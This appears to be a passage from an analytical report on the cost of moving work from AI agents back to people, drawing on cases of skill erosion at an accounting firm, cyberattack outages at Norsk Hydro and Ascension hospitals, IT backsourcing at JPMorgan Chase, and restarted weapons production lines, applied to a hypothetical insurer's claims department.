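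Until recruits learn to catch errors, experienced staff could check their work. At the review speed assumed earlier, checking every claim would take nearly all the time of the department's eight remaining people, leaving them little for training or difficult cases. Reviewing only large payments, rejections and a random sample of the rest would free some of that time, but more errors would get through.

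### What the experiments provided in advance

These experiments mostly tested chatbots and tools that suggest text, so they apply only by analogy to an adviser such as Scientist AI, which would estimate and explain without acting. Such a system might help an adjuster less with performing a task if it gave her a probability of fraud instead of a message she could send. It might help her more with finding errors, because she could use a reliable probability to decide which cases to review again.

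She would still have to use the probability well, and an explanation might not make her more critical. In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Another option is an adviser that gives no answer when it is unsure. The software company's tool already did this when it had too few examples of a situation, leaving staff to reply on their own. A recruit with no experienced colleague available would then have no help when she needs it most.

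The participants also had the equipment and access they needed. Alibaba's staff could see customers' order histories and search a library of standard replies, and the biology novices worked in a fully equipped laboratory. An insurer would have to restore its staff's tools and permissions before advice could help them.

Advice also doesn't supply people, although it can reduce how many a firm needs. The earlier figure of 75 people for the invented claims department assumed that advice halves the time per claim, a far larger saving than either customer-support study measured. With the 15% productivity gain seen at the software company, the department would need about 130 people, and even with the 36% gain seen among the least skilled fifth of workers, it would need about 110. An up-to-date AI adviser might save more time on claims than those tools did on chats, since it can read and summarize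 long documents.

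## What happened when automation was taken away

Experimenters usually take an AI tool away for minutes or hours, whereas a firm that returns work to people may have to manage without it for years. The best-documented similar case is an accounting firm that switched off software its accountants had come to depend on. Cyberattacks have also forced factories and hospitals to work by hand for several weeks. In each case, people had to take over work a computer system had been doing, though none of the cases involved AI agents.

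### An accounting firm switches off its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) uses the pseudonym AccComp for the firm. AccComp is based in Northern Europe and has nearly 1,000 employees, and its services include keeping other companies' accounts. Some of these clients, particularly energy companies, own a lot of expensive equipment.

Equipment loses value every year, and accountants must record the loss. In AccComp's country, a company can record different amounts in its accounts and its tax return. Suppose it writes off €10,000 a year on a turbine in its accounts and €15,000 in its tax return. After three years the totals differ by €15,000. An accountant should record that difference as it grows, because a missed entry becomes harder to trace every year. The law gives little practical guidance, so people learn this work mainly by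 doing it.

In 2008 AccComp introduced software for the task. Accountants entered each item's price and a depreciation method, and the software calculated the rest. Its reports looked exactly like the tax office's own form and included answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The vendor updated the rules when the law changed. To preserve some expertise, AccComp made one accountant the "key user", who attended outside training and then taught the others.

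In 2015 management replaced this software and the main accounting system with a single standard system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do much of the work in Excel. Managers hadn't understood how much the old software did. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the accountants also struggled to say which features they needed, because they didn't know everything the old software had done for them. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards.

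For several months nothing seemed wrong. Then the tax agency and some clients asked why figures in the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had been recording the differences in depreciation, a task the old software had done automatically. One accountant recalled that the planners of the new system had dropped this function as a "luxury feature", and that a year passed before anyone noticed. AccComp had to call in the old vendor's consultants, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. Another accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

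The accountants then began to relearn the work. They could still open the old software offline, so they looked up how it had treated long-standing clients and copied its forms into Excel to work out its logic. They studied the software's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. AccComp ran workshops on example cases and sent staff to courses at the Chamber of Commerce, this time making attendance compulsory. The accountants also wrote manuals so the firm would have the knowledge in future.

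By mid-2017, roughly two years after the accountants lost the software, their skills were clearly improving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues judged this from interviews and did not test anyone. They don't report how many working hours the recovery took or how much was spent on consultants, but one accountant who had previously handled fixed assets only on the side now spent most of her time on them.

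The accountants had relied on the software for over a decade, from 2005 to 2015, according to the 2018 paper, but for seven years, from 2008, according to the 2023 paper. The 2023 dates seem more reliable because the team leader who managed the software's introduction had only just joined AccComp at the time. The interviews began in late 2016, and the list of interviewees shows that he had been at the firm for nine years.

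AccComp later tried to automate the more repetitive steps again, but expected its accountants to understand them. The accounting manager said he valued the knowledge his staff had regained, but he still saw automation as the way forward because profit margins in outsourced accounting are thin.

### Why nobody noticed

Skill erosion stayed hidden at AccComp because the accountants' ordinary work no longer tested their skills. The software made so few mistakes that neither the tax office nor the auditors complained. In earlier years, answering a question from the tax office had shown whether an accountant understood her own figures. With the software, she could copy the prepared answer, and one accountant remembered doing so without much thought.

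The firm also gave its accountants training and software with a help key that explained how it had processed each item. The accountants rarely pressed the key, and one recalled that she often stopped listening in training sessions because the software would take care of any new rules. A manager who checked only whether staff had explanations and training could have thought the firm was maintaining its expertise. To discover the problem, the manager would have had to give someone a difficult case and switch the software off.

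In *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating…* (Athow, 2025), Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, said that the system was in a way "too perfect" for anyone to treat the loss of skill as urgent. An insurer may face the same difficulty with agents that explain their decisions. The explanations help only if employees read them, and employees have little reason to do so if the decisions are nearly always right.

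According to the 2018 paper, at least one accountant had not done fixed-asset accounting before the software arrived, so the software had kept her from learning the skill rather than causing her to forget it. If AccComp had replaced more of its staff during those years, more of them would have been in her position.

The errors at AccComp were discovered only long after the return to manual work, and a similar delay could be expensive elsewhere. Suppose the hypothetical claims department, which receives 600 claims a day, returns to manual work and its staff omit a check that affects the outcome of one claim in a hundred. If nobody notices for six months, about 750 claims will be wrong. In a planned return, the department could list everything its agents do before switching them off, and run manual and automated processing side by side until the results agree.

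### How reliance feeds on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain AccComp's decline with a model of four feedback loops. It starts from a burdensome task, which people can make easier in two ways. They can get better at it by following each step, keeping up with the rules and checking the results. This approach, which the researchers call mindful conduction, builds skill and gradually makes the task less of a burden. Alternatively, people can hand the task to software, which relieves them immediately but teaches them little. Once the software works, they have less reason to build the skill.

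The researchers borrowed this pattern from the management writer Peter Senge, who calls it "shifting the burden". For example, coffee relieves tiredness quickly, so a person can put off getting more sleep, and then needs more coffee.

The other two loops make the reliance grow. Accountants who find that the software is always right become complacent and pay less attention to what it does, so their skill declines. The task then becomes harder to do themselves, which gives them another reason to rely on the software. The software also saves time, which improves the firm's performance. Managers see this benefit and no obvious harm, so they become complacent too and stop insisting that staff stay in practice. At AccComp, only the key user had to attend outside training, and nobody assessed the other accountants' skills.

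Outside pressure can interrupt the managers' loop. For example, a hospital may keep training its staff because the public expects doctors and nurses to be competent. The software's quality also matters, because accountants will rely on it more if it rarely fails and can handle complicated cases. By this reasoning, agents that sometimes make obvious mistakes would erode skills more slowly than agents that are almost always right, much as Bainbridge argued about reliable automation.

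The model has no numbers, so an insurer couldn't use it to estimate whether its adjusters' skills would last one year or five. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also presented the model to four people at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing. Practitioners therefore recognize the pattern, but their recognition is weaker evidence than observing the pattern in their firms.

It is also hard to know how much of the decline was due to complacency. The experiments on skill retention suggest that an accountant who never practised would have lost some of her skills even if she worried constantly about losing them. Making people explain the software's results may be enough if complacency is the main cause, but if the main cause is lack of practice, they need to do the work themselves. In the interview with Athow, Penttinen and his colleague Joona Ruissalo recommend measures of both kinds,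 including training environments without automation and audits in which employees must justify an output. They were still writing a paper on such measures in 2025.

AccComp's key user was in effect its only practised reserve. If each specialist has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year (an invented figure), a firm with one specialist has a 10% chance of losing that person, while a firm with three has a 0.1% chance of losing them all, provided each decides independently. But AccComp's key user left after a decision that other specialists might have disliked just as much, so they might have left too. After the crisis, the firm tried to spread the knowledge across the team so that people would turn to the team leader for help last rather than first.

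### How far AccComp resembles a firm with agents

The 2023 paper draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, but only 13 of them worked at AccComp and four had experienced the skill erosion themselves. The 2018 paper, which used the first 18 interviews, included three people who had worked with both the old and the new system. The researchers arrived after the software had gone, so they relied on memories of how skilled people used to be. The accountants also wanted the automation back, which gave them a reason to emphasize how hard the work was without it. Still, several described the missing entries or the consultants' repairs, which are harder to exaggerate than a feeling of lost skill.

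Some of the trouble came from poor planning. The new system lacked a necessary function, which could have caused errors even if every accountant had stayed in practice, though they would probably have noticed the errors sooner.

AccComp also automated only one narrow task. Its accountants went on doing other accounting, and most of what they needed for the recovery was still available. After deep staff cuts, an insurer might have much less to work with:

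| What helped AccComp | What an insurer might face after deep cuts |
|---|---|
| The accountants still had their jobs and their general accounting skills | Most adjusters have gone, and recruits must learn both the trade and the firm's own process |
| The team leader and the head of the unit had done the task by hand | The managers who remain may only have supervised agents |
| The old software still opened, and staff could work out its calculations in Excel | The provider may control the agents' records, and a language model's decisions may not follow a fixed formula |
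| The vendor's consultants knew the task in detail | The provider may be the reason for the return, and it may know little about insurance claims |
| Outside courses taught the task | Courses may disappear if most insurers use agents |

The comparison is less discouraging if the insurer has an AI adviser, which AccComp's accountants lacked. A good adviser could have explained the tax rules and might have spotted that entries were missing. The accountants could also have asked it to list every step in the old manual that they now had to do themselves. That list would have been especially useful to people who didn't know what they had forgotten.

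AccComp's timetable therefore can't simply be applied to a whole department. It suggests that even people who keep their jobs and have expert help may need a year or more to relearn a complicated task, at least if nobody has planned the change. The closest evidence in this case for a firm that has dismissed those people is the key user's departure, which forced AccComp to buy the missing expertise from outside.

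### Weeks without computers at Norsk Hydro

Unlike AccComp, which chose when to switch its software off, the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro lost most of its computer systems overnight in a cyberattack in March 2019. The entire workforce used pen and paper in the first days, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019), an article published by Microsoft, which helped with the recovery. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communication, says most of the company then spent six to eight weeks working as if it had thrown its computers and phones out of the window.

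Output depended on the kind of work. Hydro's smelters in Norway kept running, partly by hand. Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into components for carmakers and builders, suffered most. It was operating at 50% of capacity on the first Friday and expected to reach 60% by the following Monday, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019) reports that the business was producing about 85% of its normal output five weeks after the attack. Office work recovered more slowly. In early April, when most of the company's production was back to normal or close to it, Claims Journal's *Norsk Hydro's Production Near Normal after Cyber Attack* (2019) still described delays in reporting, billing and invoicing.

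Hydro was restoring its computers during the improvement from 50% to 85%, so the improvement doesn't show how quickly people relearned manual work. In Denmark, for example, IT staff bought a server and 25 PCs and quickly programmed a new system for the factory floor, according to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*. People working entirely by hand would presumably have produced less.

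Many plants could keep running, since their machines weren't directly connected to the company's IT platform, but staff no longer knew what customers had ordered. They searched wastepaper baskets for printouts. A plant in Belgium was largely unaffected because its sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed all the orders every Monday morning. In Hamburg, staff had a printed list of 16,000 spare parts. In Britain, technicians drew plans with pencils and rulers and sent them to customers by fax or WhatsApp.

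An insurer would find it impractical to print every policy each week, but it could keep a copy of its policies and open claims that employees can read if the usual systems fail. If it loses only its agents and can still access its files, it avoids much of what slowed Hydro down.

Hydro also lacked some of the necessary skills. Molland says some machines were so automated that nobody working there had ever run them manually. Retired employees who knew how to run them volunteered to come back. Briggs adds that they also knew the old paper system. Newspapers wrote that pensioners had saved the company, which Molland considers an exaggeration. Neither source gives the number who returned or how much of the output depended on them.

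Even a retiree who remembered how to run a machine needed manual controls to do it. Molland says Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" in places, and the company concluded that it should restore some manual controls. An insurer's equivalent would be a claims screen that an adjuster can use from start to finish without an AI agent.

Retirees can fill the gap only if they did the work the old way recently enough to remember it. If an insurer handed its claims over to agents this year, former adjusters could probably help in 2030, with some retraining. By 2050 many would be unavailable, and the rest would remember policies the insurer no longer sells. People replaced by agents might also be less willing to help than employees who had retired normally.

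Hydro's documented losses came to more than 800 million Norwegian kroner, or roughly $71 million by Briggs's account. Neither source separates lost production from the cost of rebuilding the computer systems, so the figure doesn't show how much working by hand cost. Hydro also couldn't have kept up the emergency effort indefinitely. Its own summary of the attack (*2019*) describes the manual procedures as work-intensive and says the company worked around the clock with everyone available.

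Above all, Hydro still had its workforce. In the hypothetical claims department, the eight remaining people could process 64 of the 600 daily claims (11%), and only if they had kept in practice and had an AI adviser. Hydro's worst-hit business managed 50% in its first week.

### A month of paper at Ascension's hospitals

Hospitals are a better comparison for an insurer in one respect, because much of their work depends on passing information between people. In May 2024, a cyberattack hit Ascension, a Catholic health system that then had 140 US hospitals. Staff lost access to electronic health records, some phones, and systems for ordering tests and medicines. *Hard Reboot*, an article by the union National Nurses United, says key systems were out for roughly a month.

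Nurses continued to treat patients but had to write everything down. At two hospitals in Wichita, staff announced medical emergencies over the loudspeakers because their pagers didn't work, according to Fortune (2024). In Baltimore, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit made a shared spreadsheet of the infants' medicines. The Baltimore Banner reports that they checked, printed and faxed the list to the pharmacy every shift for four weeks, although one of them had never used a fax machine.

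Connie Smith, a union leader in Milwaukee, told the broadcaster WPR that "a lot of our nurses" had never kept paper records either. Older colleagues remembered the paper system, and by the end of the first day nurses at one hospital had organized a crash course. Teaching a nurse to fill in a chart is much quicker than teaching someone to care for a sick infant, so Ascension could recover this skill within days.

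But staff who remembered the old method no longer had all the tools it relied on. KCUR (2024) reports nurses as saying that paper took longer than it had before the hospitals went digital, because they lacked the carbon-copy forms and fax machines that had made it easier. They asked for more staff to handle the extra tasks and said they weren't getting them. For an insurer, the two hours a claim used to take by hand may therefore be too low an estimate for the first months after a return to manual work. That figure dates from when staff had the old forms and a colleague in the next room who knew whom to call.

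Ascension said it had trained its care teams for such disruptions. But a nurse in Austin who remembered paper charts said her hospital wasn't ready for the sudden change, according to GBH's *How the Ascension cyberattack is disrupting care at hospitals* (2024). Both statements may be true, because nurses in Baltimore had been trained for outages lasting hours and then worked under those conditions for four weeks. A department can get through an afternoon by postponing whatever isn't urgent, but over a month it has to do the postponed work.

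Working on paper for a month also affected patients. More than a dozen doctors and nurses told Michigan Public and KFF Health News that the attack had compromised care. KFF Health News' *Experts* lists delayed and lost laboratory results among the lapses. These accounts don't establish how often care went wrong or how many patients the hospitals treated compared with a normal month. Some of the nurses' unions were also campaigning for more staff or negotiating contracts, so they had a reason to emphasize the strain. Ascension had a reason to play it down.

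The nurses had cared for patients every day before the attack and continued to during it, but they lost a way of recording and sharing information. An adjuster who lost the agents that had investigated and decided her claims for five years would also have to resume exercising professional judgment, which no one-day course could teach her. She would probably still have her computer, though, for recording and sharing information.

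### When an AI service stops

Losing access to an AI model is closer to moving work back from agents to people than a cyberattack is, because the firm usually keeps its files and other software. In 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to do without the model for about 18 days, and some government offices were told to stop using a model. These interruptions alone don't show that people took over the work, since users could have switched to another model or let the work wait. Only a record of who did the work in the meantime would show whether human execution capacity was sufficient.

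Switching models would leave most of the work automated, but it may still require human skill. Ruissalo points out in the interview with Athow that instructions that have long produced accurate results can stop doing so when the model changes, as when OpenAI moved users from its GPT-4 models to GPT-5. Someone has to notice when the results get worse. Employees who have stopped checking the output, as AccComp's accountants did, could switch models within a day but then pass on the new model's mistakes for months.

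Waiting for the agents to return can also create a backlog that takes longer to clear than the interruption itself lasted. An 18-day interruption includes about 13 working days, in which the claims department would receive 7,800 claims. The agents could process these quickly once they return, but people must still review the results. Eight reviewers can check 640 claims a day, and 600 new ones arrive daily, which leaves time for only 40 from the backlog. Clearing it would take 195 working days, or 39 if each reviewer worked two extra hours a day.

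The department could avoid most of that backlog by switching to another provider's agents in the first few days, so it has good reason to prepare for a switch even if it never expects to return work to people. Few firms in the TCS survey had a company-wide plan for switching providers.

A firm that went back to human work for those 18 days would learn whether it had enough people and whether they could still open and decide a claim, but it would learn much less about the quality of their decisions. At AccComp, the accountants had worked without their software for months before anyone asked about the figures.

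## Bringing back outsourced work and restarting stopped production

Firms have often brought work back in-house, though usually from a contractor rather than a machine. Manufacturers have also reopened production lines they closed years earlier. In these cases, unlike in the cyberattacks, many of the people who knew how to do the work were no longer employed by the firm when it wanted the work back.

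### What a client loses when it outsources

A firm that outsources a task usually transfers the staff who did it to the supplier or lets them go. According to Handley (2012), firms pursuing aggressive cost savings often dispose of the resources that used to do the work, and can lose significant operational capability as a result.

The client may also lose the ability to specify and check the work. Suppose an insurer contracts out its burglary claims. At first, its managers know that a proper investigation takes about two hours and usually includes a call to the customer. Ten years later, they may know only what the contract says. If one supplier quotes four hours per claim and another quotes one, the managers can't tell whether the first is padding the bill or the second is skipping the call. They would also find it hard to take the work back, since they would have to hire and judge adjusters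 without knowing what good work looks like.

Outsourcing can leave a similar gap when a firm buys a new technology. Weigelt (2009), in *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance*, points out that a firm can get access to a technology through outsourcing and still be unable to fit it into its existing processes. Weigelt and Sarkar (2012), in *Performance implications of outsourcing for technological innovations*, explore how firms that outsource while a technology is still emerging gain efficiency but lose adaptability. An insurer whose provider sets up and maintains its agents might process claims cheaply but not know how to redesign the process when it wants to bring people back. Neither study is about the cost of taking work back. Firms that have done it provide better evidence on that.

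### JPMorgan Chase takes back its computers

Backsourcing means bringing contracted-out work back in-house. In December 2002, JPMorgan Chase announced a seven-year, $5 billion contract for IBM to run much of the bank's technology infrastructure, and about 4,000 employees and contractors moved to IBM. The bank cancelled the contract in September 2004, 21 months after it took effect, according to Baseline. It took back its data centres, help desks and networks. Finextra's *JPMorgan Chase terminates IBM outsourcing contract* dates the start of the staff transfer to January 2005.

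The return was quick because the bank had little to rebuild. Bank Systems & Technology's *JPMorgan Chase Cancels Outsourcing Deal With IBM* notes that the bank was rehiring the same 4,000 people, and the bank later told Baseline that it had recovered nearly all of them. They had kept supporting the bank's systems while they were IBM staff, so they were still in practice.

JPMorgan Chase had also just merged with Bank One, which had invested more than $500 million in three data centres. JPMorgan's new president, Jamie Dimon, had already cancelled a $2 billion technology contract with IBM and AT&T in 2002, when he was head of Bank One, according to McDougall (2004), in *Chase Cancels IBM Outsourcing Deal, True To Its President's Form*. The bank said in a statement, reported in Datamation's *IBM Loses JPMorgan Outsourcing Deal*, that the merger had given it enough tools, processes and scale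 to run its own infrastructure. EWeek's *JPMorgan Reclaims IT* adds that top management and the head of technology have to agree about keeping the work in-house, which they might not at most companies.

Whether the return saved money is less clear. The bank no longer paid IBM's margins of 15% to 20% on hardware and software, but its chief information officer, Austin Adams, told Baseline that it was too early to put a figure on the total. The bank also said its operations were as efficient as they had been under IBM. In a year it had completed 500 system conversions, including one, begun by IBM, that moved 94 million credit card accounts to a single system. These claims come from managers defending their own decision, and they omit the cost of the transfer.

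An insurer that stopped using AI agents would be unlikely to bring its claims work back in-house as quickly. IBM had 4,000 people to transfer back, whereas a provider of AI agents employs engineers and probably nobody who has recently handled the insurer's claims.

### Restarted aircraft lines

When a factory stops making something, its workers usually disperse. In the early 1990s, as the US military cut purchases after the Cold War, the research organization RAND studied how hard it would be to restart production. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, Large and colleagues, 1993) uses data on 11 aircraft, helicopter and missile programmes. Seven of these had stopped and restarted, and the data on the others came from restart proposals or records of a shutdown.

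For major aircraft, the first delivery came about three years after the restart contract, one or two years faster than in the original programme. The table compares the labour required for the first unit after a restart with the labour for the first unit ever built. It also compares the learning curves, where a lower percentage means faster improvement.

| Type of labour | First restarted unit, as a share of the original first unit | Original learning curve | Learning curve after restart |
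|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 52% | 80% | 88% |
| Quality assurance | 52% | 76% | 84% |
| Tooling | 40% | 69% | 74% |
| Engineering | 29% | 61% | 79% |

Each average covers only three to ten comparisons. Birkler and colleagues conclude that restarting an old aircraft line should be significantly cheaper than the original programme was. That comparison helps a defence department choose between more of an old aircraft and a new design. But a firm returning to human work would want to compare its performance after the restart with its performance just before it stopped, and by that standard the figures are much worse.

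Suppose a factory built 200 aircraft on an 80% curve before it closed. The last one took about 18% as much labour as the first. If the first aircraft after the restart takes 52% as much labour as the original first, it needs nearly three times as much as the last one before the gap. On the flatter 88% curve, the factory then has to build about 300 aircraft to get back to its old level of labour per aircraft. In 16 of 20 comparisons using real data, the first unit after the restart took at least as much labour as the tenth unit of the original run.

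The length of the gap had no significant relationship with labour per unit, although it did matter in the data that included the one-off costs of setting up the line again. The analysis covered so few programmes, however, that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Manufacturers at a RAND workshop agreed that a firm loses whatever it is going to lose in the first year or two. This conflicts with the formula in the section on production records, which assumes a constant monthly loss that would leave almost nothing after ten years. In Lockheed's experience, some learning survives even a ten-year gap, provided the approach to tooling stays the same. Drawings, tools and written procedures may therefore limit how much learning a factory loses.

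If most of the loss of capacity in claims departments also happens in the first two years, an insurer that has used agents for two years would lose little more by the fifth year. But it would probably keep less of its original capacity than an aircraft factory would, because less of an adjuster's knowledge is built into tools.

### What to keep when a line closes

Birkler and colleagues also asked manufacturers what to preserve when shutting down a production line. The resulting list has 40 items, including drawings, test procedures, supplier lists and detailed build plans. Of these, 26 seemed very important, and only three of those were expensive to keep: assembly tools, master gauges and unique machine tools. Planners should assume that essentially none of the current workers will be there for the restart. The researchers also recommend filming the assembly work and interviewing key employees.

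One aerospace firm assigned 50 to 75 people to such preparations for about 18 months. Another 25 followed the last unit down the production line and recorded every difference between the plans and what workers actually did. Rockwell spent about $10 million of its own money to store tools from the B-1A bomber, and estimated that this saved about $1 billion in tooling costs for the later B-1B. Even if Rockwell exaggerated the savings tenfold, they were still about ten times what it spent.

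Most contractors don't prepare for a restart when they close a production line, because they can't charge the cost to a current contract and the line will probably never reopen. In the past, some had an incentive to prevent a restart, since the old product might compete with their new one. A provider of AI agents would have a similar reason not to help its customers preserve their manual processes.

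Before agents take over, an insurer could have a few employees follow several hundred claims from the first call to the payment and note each departure from the manual. The experience of US Army ammunition plants suggests this would be worth the effort. Plant staff told RAND researchers that the records might not show a process change if workers had made it through waivers instead of a formal design change. For one naval shell, last made in the 1950s, the plants couldn't find anyone who had ever run the line.

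The alternative is to keep the line running slowly. According to a rough estimate in the RAND report, reopening closed factories for the M-1 tank would cost $1 billion. Keeping them open would mean building at least ten tanks a month at $5 million each, which would cost as much after 20 months. Closing is cheaper if nobody needs the tanks and the gap is likely to last longer than 20 months. The case for keeping a small reserve of adjusters is much stronger, because the insurer has to settle the claims they practise on anyway.

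### Fogbank and the late factory

People often cite Fogbank, a classified material used in some US nuclear warheads, as an example of an organization losing the knowledge to make something. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, stopped making it in the early 1990s and later needed it to refurbish the W76 warhead. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the agency had kept few records of the process from the 1980s. Almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left, and the agency had dismantled its facilities except for a small pilot plant.

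The agency finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late, and spent $69 million on the problem. Of this, $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to developing a substitute material, and $24 million to keeping an assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice.

The delay also had a more ordinary cause, the late start of a new facility. The NNSA knew in 2000 that it had lost the expertise, so it planned two years of trial production there. The facility started about a year late because the construction schedule was unrealistic and the agency disagreed with its contractor about safety rules, which left one year for relearning instead of two. GAO observes that the facility's delay was almost exactly as long as the whole programme's.

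The agency didn't follow through on two other precautions. It moved the pilot plant's money to other programmes, and work there lapsed for a time. It also initially dropped the idea of a substitute material, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The agency had warned in its own report on an earlier warhead that this kind of reasoning is often wrong.

The NNSA denies that it lost the knowledge of how to make FOGBANK. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it says it had to create a new production capacity from scratch and that the retirements made this harder. By then it had been making the material successfully since spring 2008. A separate commentary from the Center argues that GAO's audit shows terrible management rather than a lack of expertise.

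Both explanations can be right. With experienced staff and good records, the agency would probably have needed less than two years of trial production, and a late facility would have done less harm. But the case is weak evidence that lost knowledge alone adds a year or $69 million. For an insurer, it suggests that people are likely to blame relearning for any delay, because relearning comes last in the schedule and earlier delays use up the time set aside for it.

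### Stinger missiles and Astute submarines

When Raytheon restarted production of the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, experienced workers had left and some parts were obsolete. The US had sent nearly 2,000 Stingers to Ukraine by mid-2023. The Army ordered 1,700 more in May 2022, but the Pentagon didn't expect delivery until 2026. Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023) quotes Wes Kremer, the head of Raytheon, as saying the first missiles would take about 30 months, largely because the company had to set up the factory and train its workers. Retired employees in their 70s came back to teach them, while engineers were redesigning circuit cards to replace obsolete electronics.

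Kremer didn't say how much of the 30 months each cause accounted for, and it might not be possible to tell. If 18 months of training and a 30-month redesign start on the same day, faster training wouldn't deliver the first missile any sooner. Automating the work wouldn't have saved time either, because it would have meant redesigning the missile's seeker and recertifying the weapon, so workers still install the nose cone by hand.

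According to Kremer, the Stinger had been out of production for 20 years, but parts of the supply chain had stayed active. L3Harris' *Aerojet Rocketdyne's Stinger Propulsion Contract* (2024) says motor production moved to a factory in Camden in 2007, and employees there have made about 9,000 flight motors and 2,000 launch motors. These went to foreign customers and into a programme that extends the life of existing US missiles. In that programme, workers at an Army ammunition plant replaced motors, warheads and other components, according to the U.S. Army's *Stinger maintenance work to increase service life, reliability*. If the whole supply chain had been idle for two decades, restarting production might have taken longer than 30 months.

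When Britain began building its Astute submarines, both the shipyard and the Ministry of Defence had lost expertise. The yard, at Barrow, launched the last submarine of the previous class in 1998 and began building Astute in 2001, but its designers had gone much longer without designing a new submarine. Astute entered service in 2010, almost five years late, and the first three boats cost over £1 billion more than planned. A 2011 RAND study led by John Schank attributed the trouble partly to lost skills at the yard and partly to the ministry's cuts to the technical staff who used to oversee such projects. Engineers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, helped the yard recover.

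The yard was also using new design software, and the company in charge had little experience with submarines, so nobody can say how much of the five years was due to forgetting. But the ministry's part in it is a warning for insurers, who may assume that a few managers who have never handled a claim can supervise a return.

### Which cases become known

Fogbank and Astute are famous because they went badly. Ammunition plants stop and restart small production lines fairly often, and hardly anyone outside the industry hears about it. Suppose that 10 out of 100 restarts run into serious trouble, and that journalists and auditors write about 80% of those but only 5% of the rest. They would cover eight troubled restarts and four or five smooth ones, so nearly two-thirds of the published cases would be troubled, compared with a tenth of all restarts.

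Other cases make recovery look easier than it is. A manufacturer is more likely to restart a line if it still has the tools and knows where to find the workers, so RAND's sample probably leaves out the hardest cases. Some of its data also come from companies bidding for the work, which had a reason to keep their estimates low. Published cases of backsourcing are selective too. JPMorgan Chase announced its decision once it had the data centres and an agreement on the staff, but a company that looks into taking work back and finds that it can't has nothing to announce. The published cases are therefore better for learning what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

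### Capacity held elsewhere and capacity held nowhere

In nearly all these cases, the organization had lost the capacity to do the work, but other people still had the skills and were willing to sell them back. IBM employed JPMorgan Chase's former staff, Raytheon's retirees remembered the Stinger, and Electric Boat was still designing submarines. The accounting firm that switched off its software could call in the vendor's consultants.

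Birkler and colleagues warn that their results depend on being able to hire workers who are trained or easy to train, as all the programmes they studied could. They write that restarting a line might be less practical than past experience indicates if a whole industry declined and a generation of skilled workers dispersed.

Widespread use of agents could have that effect on claims handling. Suppose an industry has 10,000 adjusters when it switches to agents and trains no new ones. If 6% of those remaining retire or otherwise become unavailable each year, about 7,300 are left after five years, 5,400 after ten and 2,900 after twenty. A single insurer that needs 67 people could find them at any of these dates. But if every insurer goes back to human adjusters at once, and AI advice halves the work, the industry needs 5,000. It would have too few from about eleven years after the switch, even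 if every available former adjuster agreed to come back. If only half agreed, it would have too few within the first year.

Contracting the work out might not help, because claims-handling companies have the same reasons as insurers to use agents. An insurer that counts on hiring a contractor in an emergency should ask how many of the contractor's staff still decide claims themselves.

In other respects an office has a much easier task than a shipyard or a missile factory. It doesn't need to find a supplier for a discontinued circuit card or certify a weapon. Trainees can practise on old claims without wasting material, and an adjuster's mistake is usually easier to correct than a badly welded hull. A return to human claims handling should therefore be quicker and cheaper than most of these restarts. But people and process knowledge would account for more of the remaining difficulty, and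 those are hard to buy if nobody has them.

An insurer that plans its return to human adjusters also has an advantage over a factory that has stopped completely, because the new adjusters can learn while the agents are still handling claims. Raytheon's trainees had no working production line to learn from.

### What exit rules require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and many other financial firms to prepare for the loss of a technology supplier. A firm that relies on an outside technology provider for a critical or important function must have an exit plan that lets it leave without disrupting its business or reducing the quality of its service. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. The firm must document the plan, test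 it sufficiently and review it periodically. Its contract with the provider must also include a transition period in which the provider keeps the service going.

These rules would help an insurer whose provider went bankrupt or raised its prices, but they don't explicitly require people to be able to do the work. An insurer could probably meet them by arranging to use another company's agents, or by running a model on its own servers, which would count as bringing the service in-house even if the insurer no longer employed any adjusters. Such a plan would fail if a regulator judged all agents unsafe for the task, and it could also fail if many insurers needed the same alternative provider in the same week.

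The NNSA discovered with Fogbank that testing matters more than having a plan. A useful test of human execution would be to switch off the agents for a random sample of claims and measure how many the staff can settle in a day, and how accurately.

A regulator who wanted to require human fallback would have to decide how much capacity to require. In the hypothetical department, being able to handle all 600 daily claims with AI advice would mean keeping 75 employees instead of eight, which would give up almost half of the staff savings from the agents. But if only 5% of claims were urgent, such as those from families who can't live in their homes after a fire, those 30 claims would take 60 hours a day at two hours each. The eight people who already review the agents' work could just about handle them without any AI, provided they had stayed in practice and the other claims could wait.

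## What surveys and payroll data show about AI job cuts

Since 2025, many firms have cut jobs and cited AI as the reason, and some have since hired people for the same work. These reversals are more like moving work from AI agents back to people than restarting a missile production line is. However, most of the figures come from companies that profit when firms hire, dismiss or reorganize staff. News reports also tend to confuse percentages of all firms with percentages of only the firms that cut jobs.

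### How many firms say they rehired

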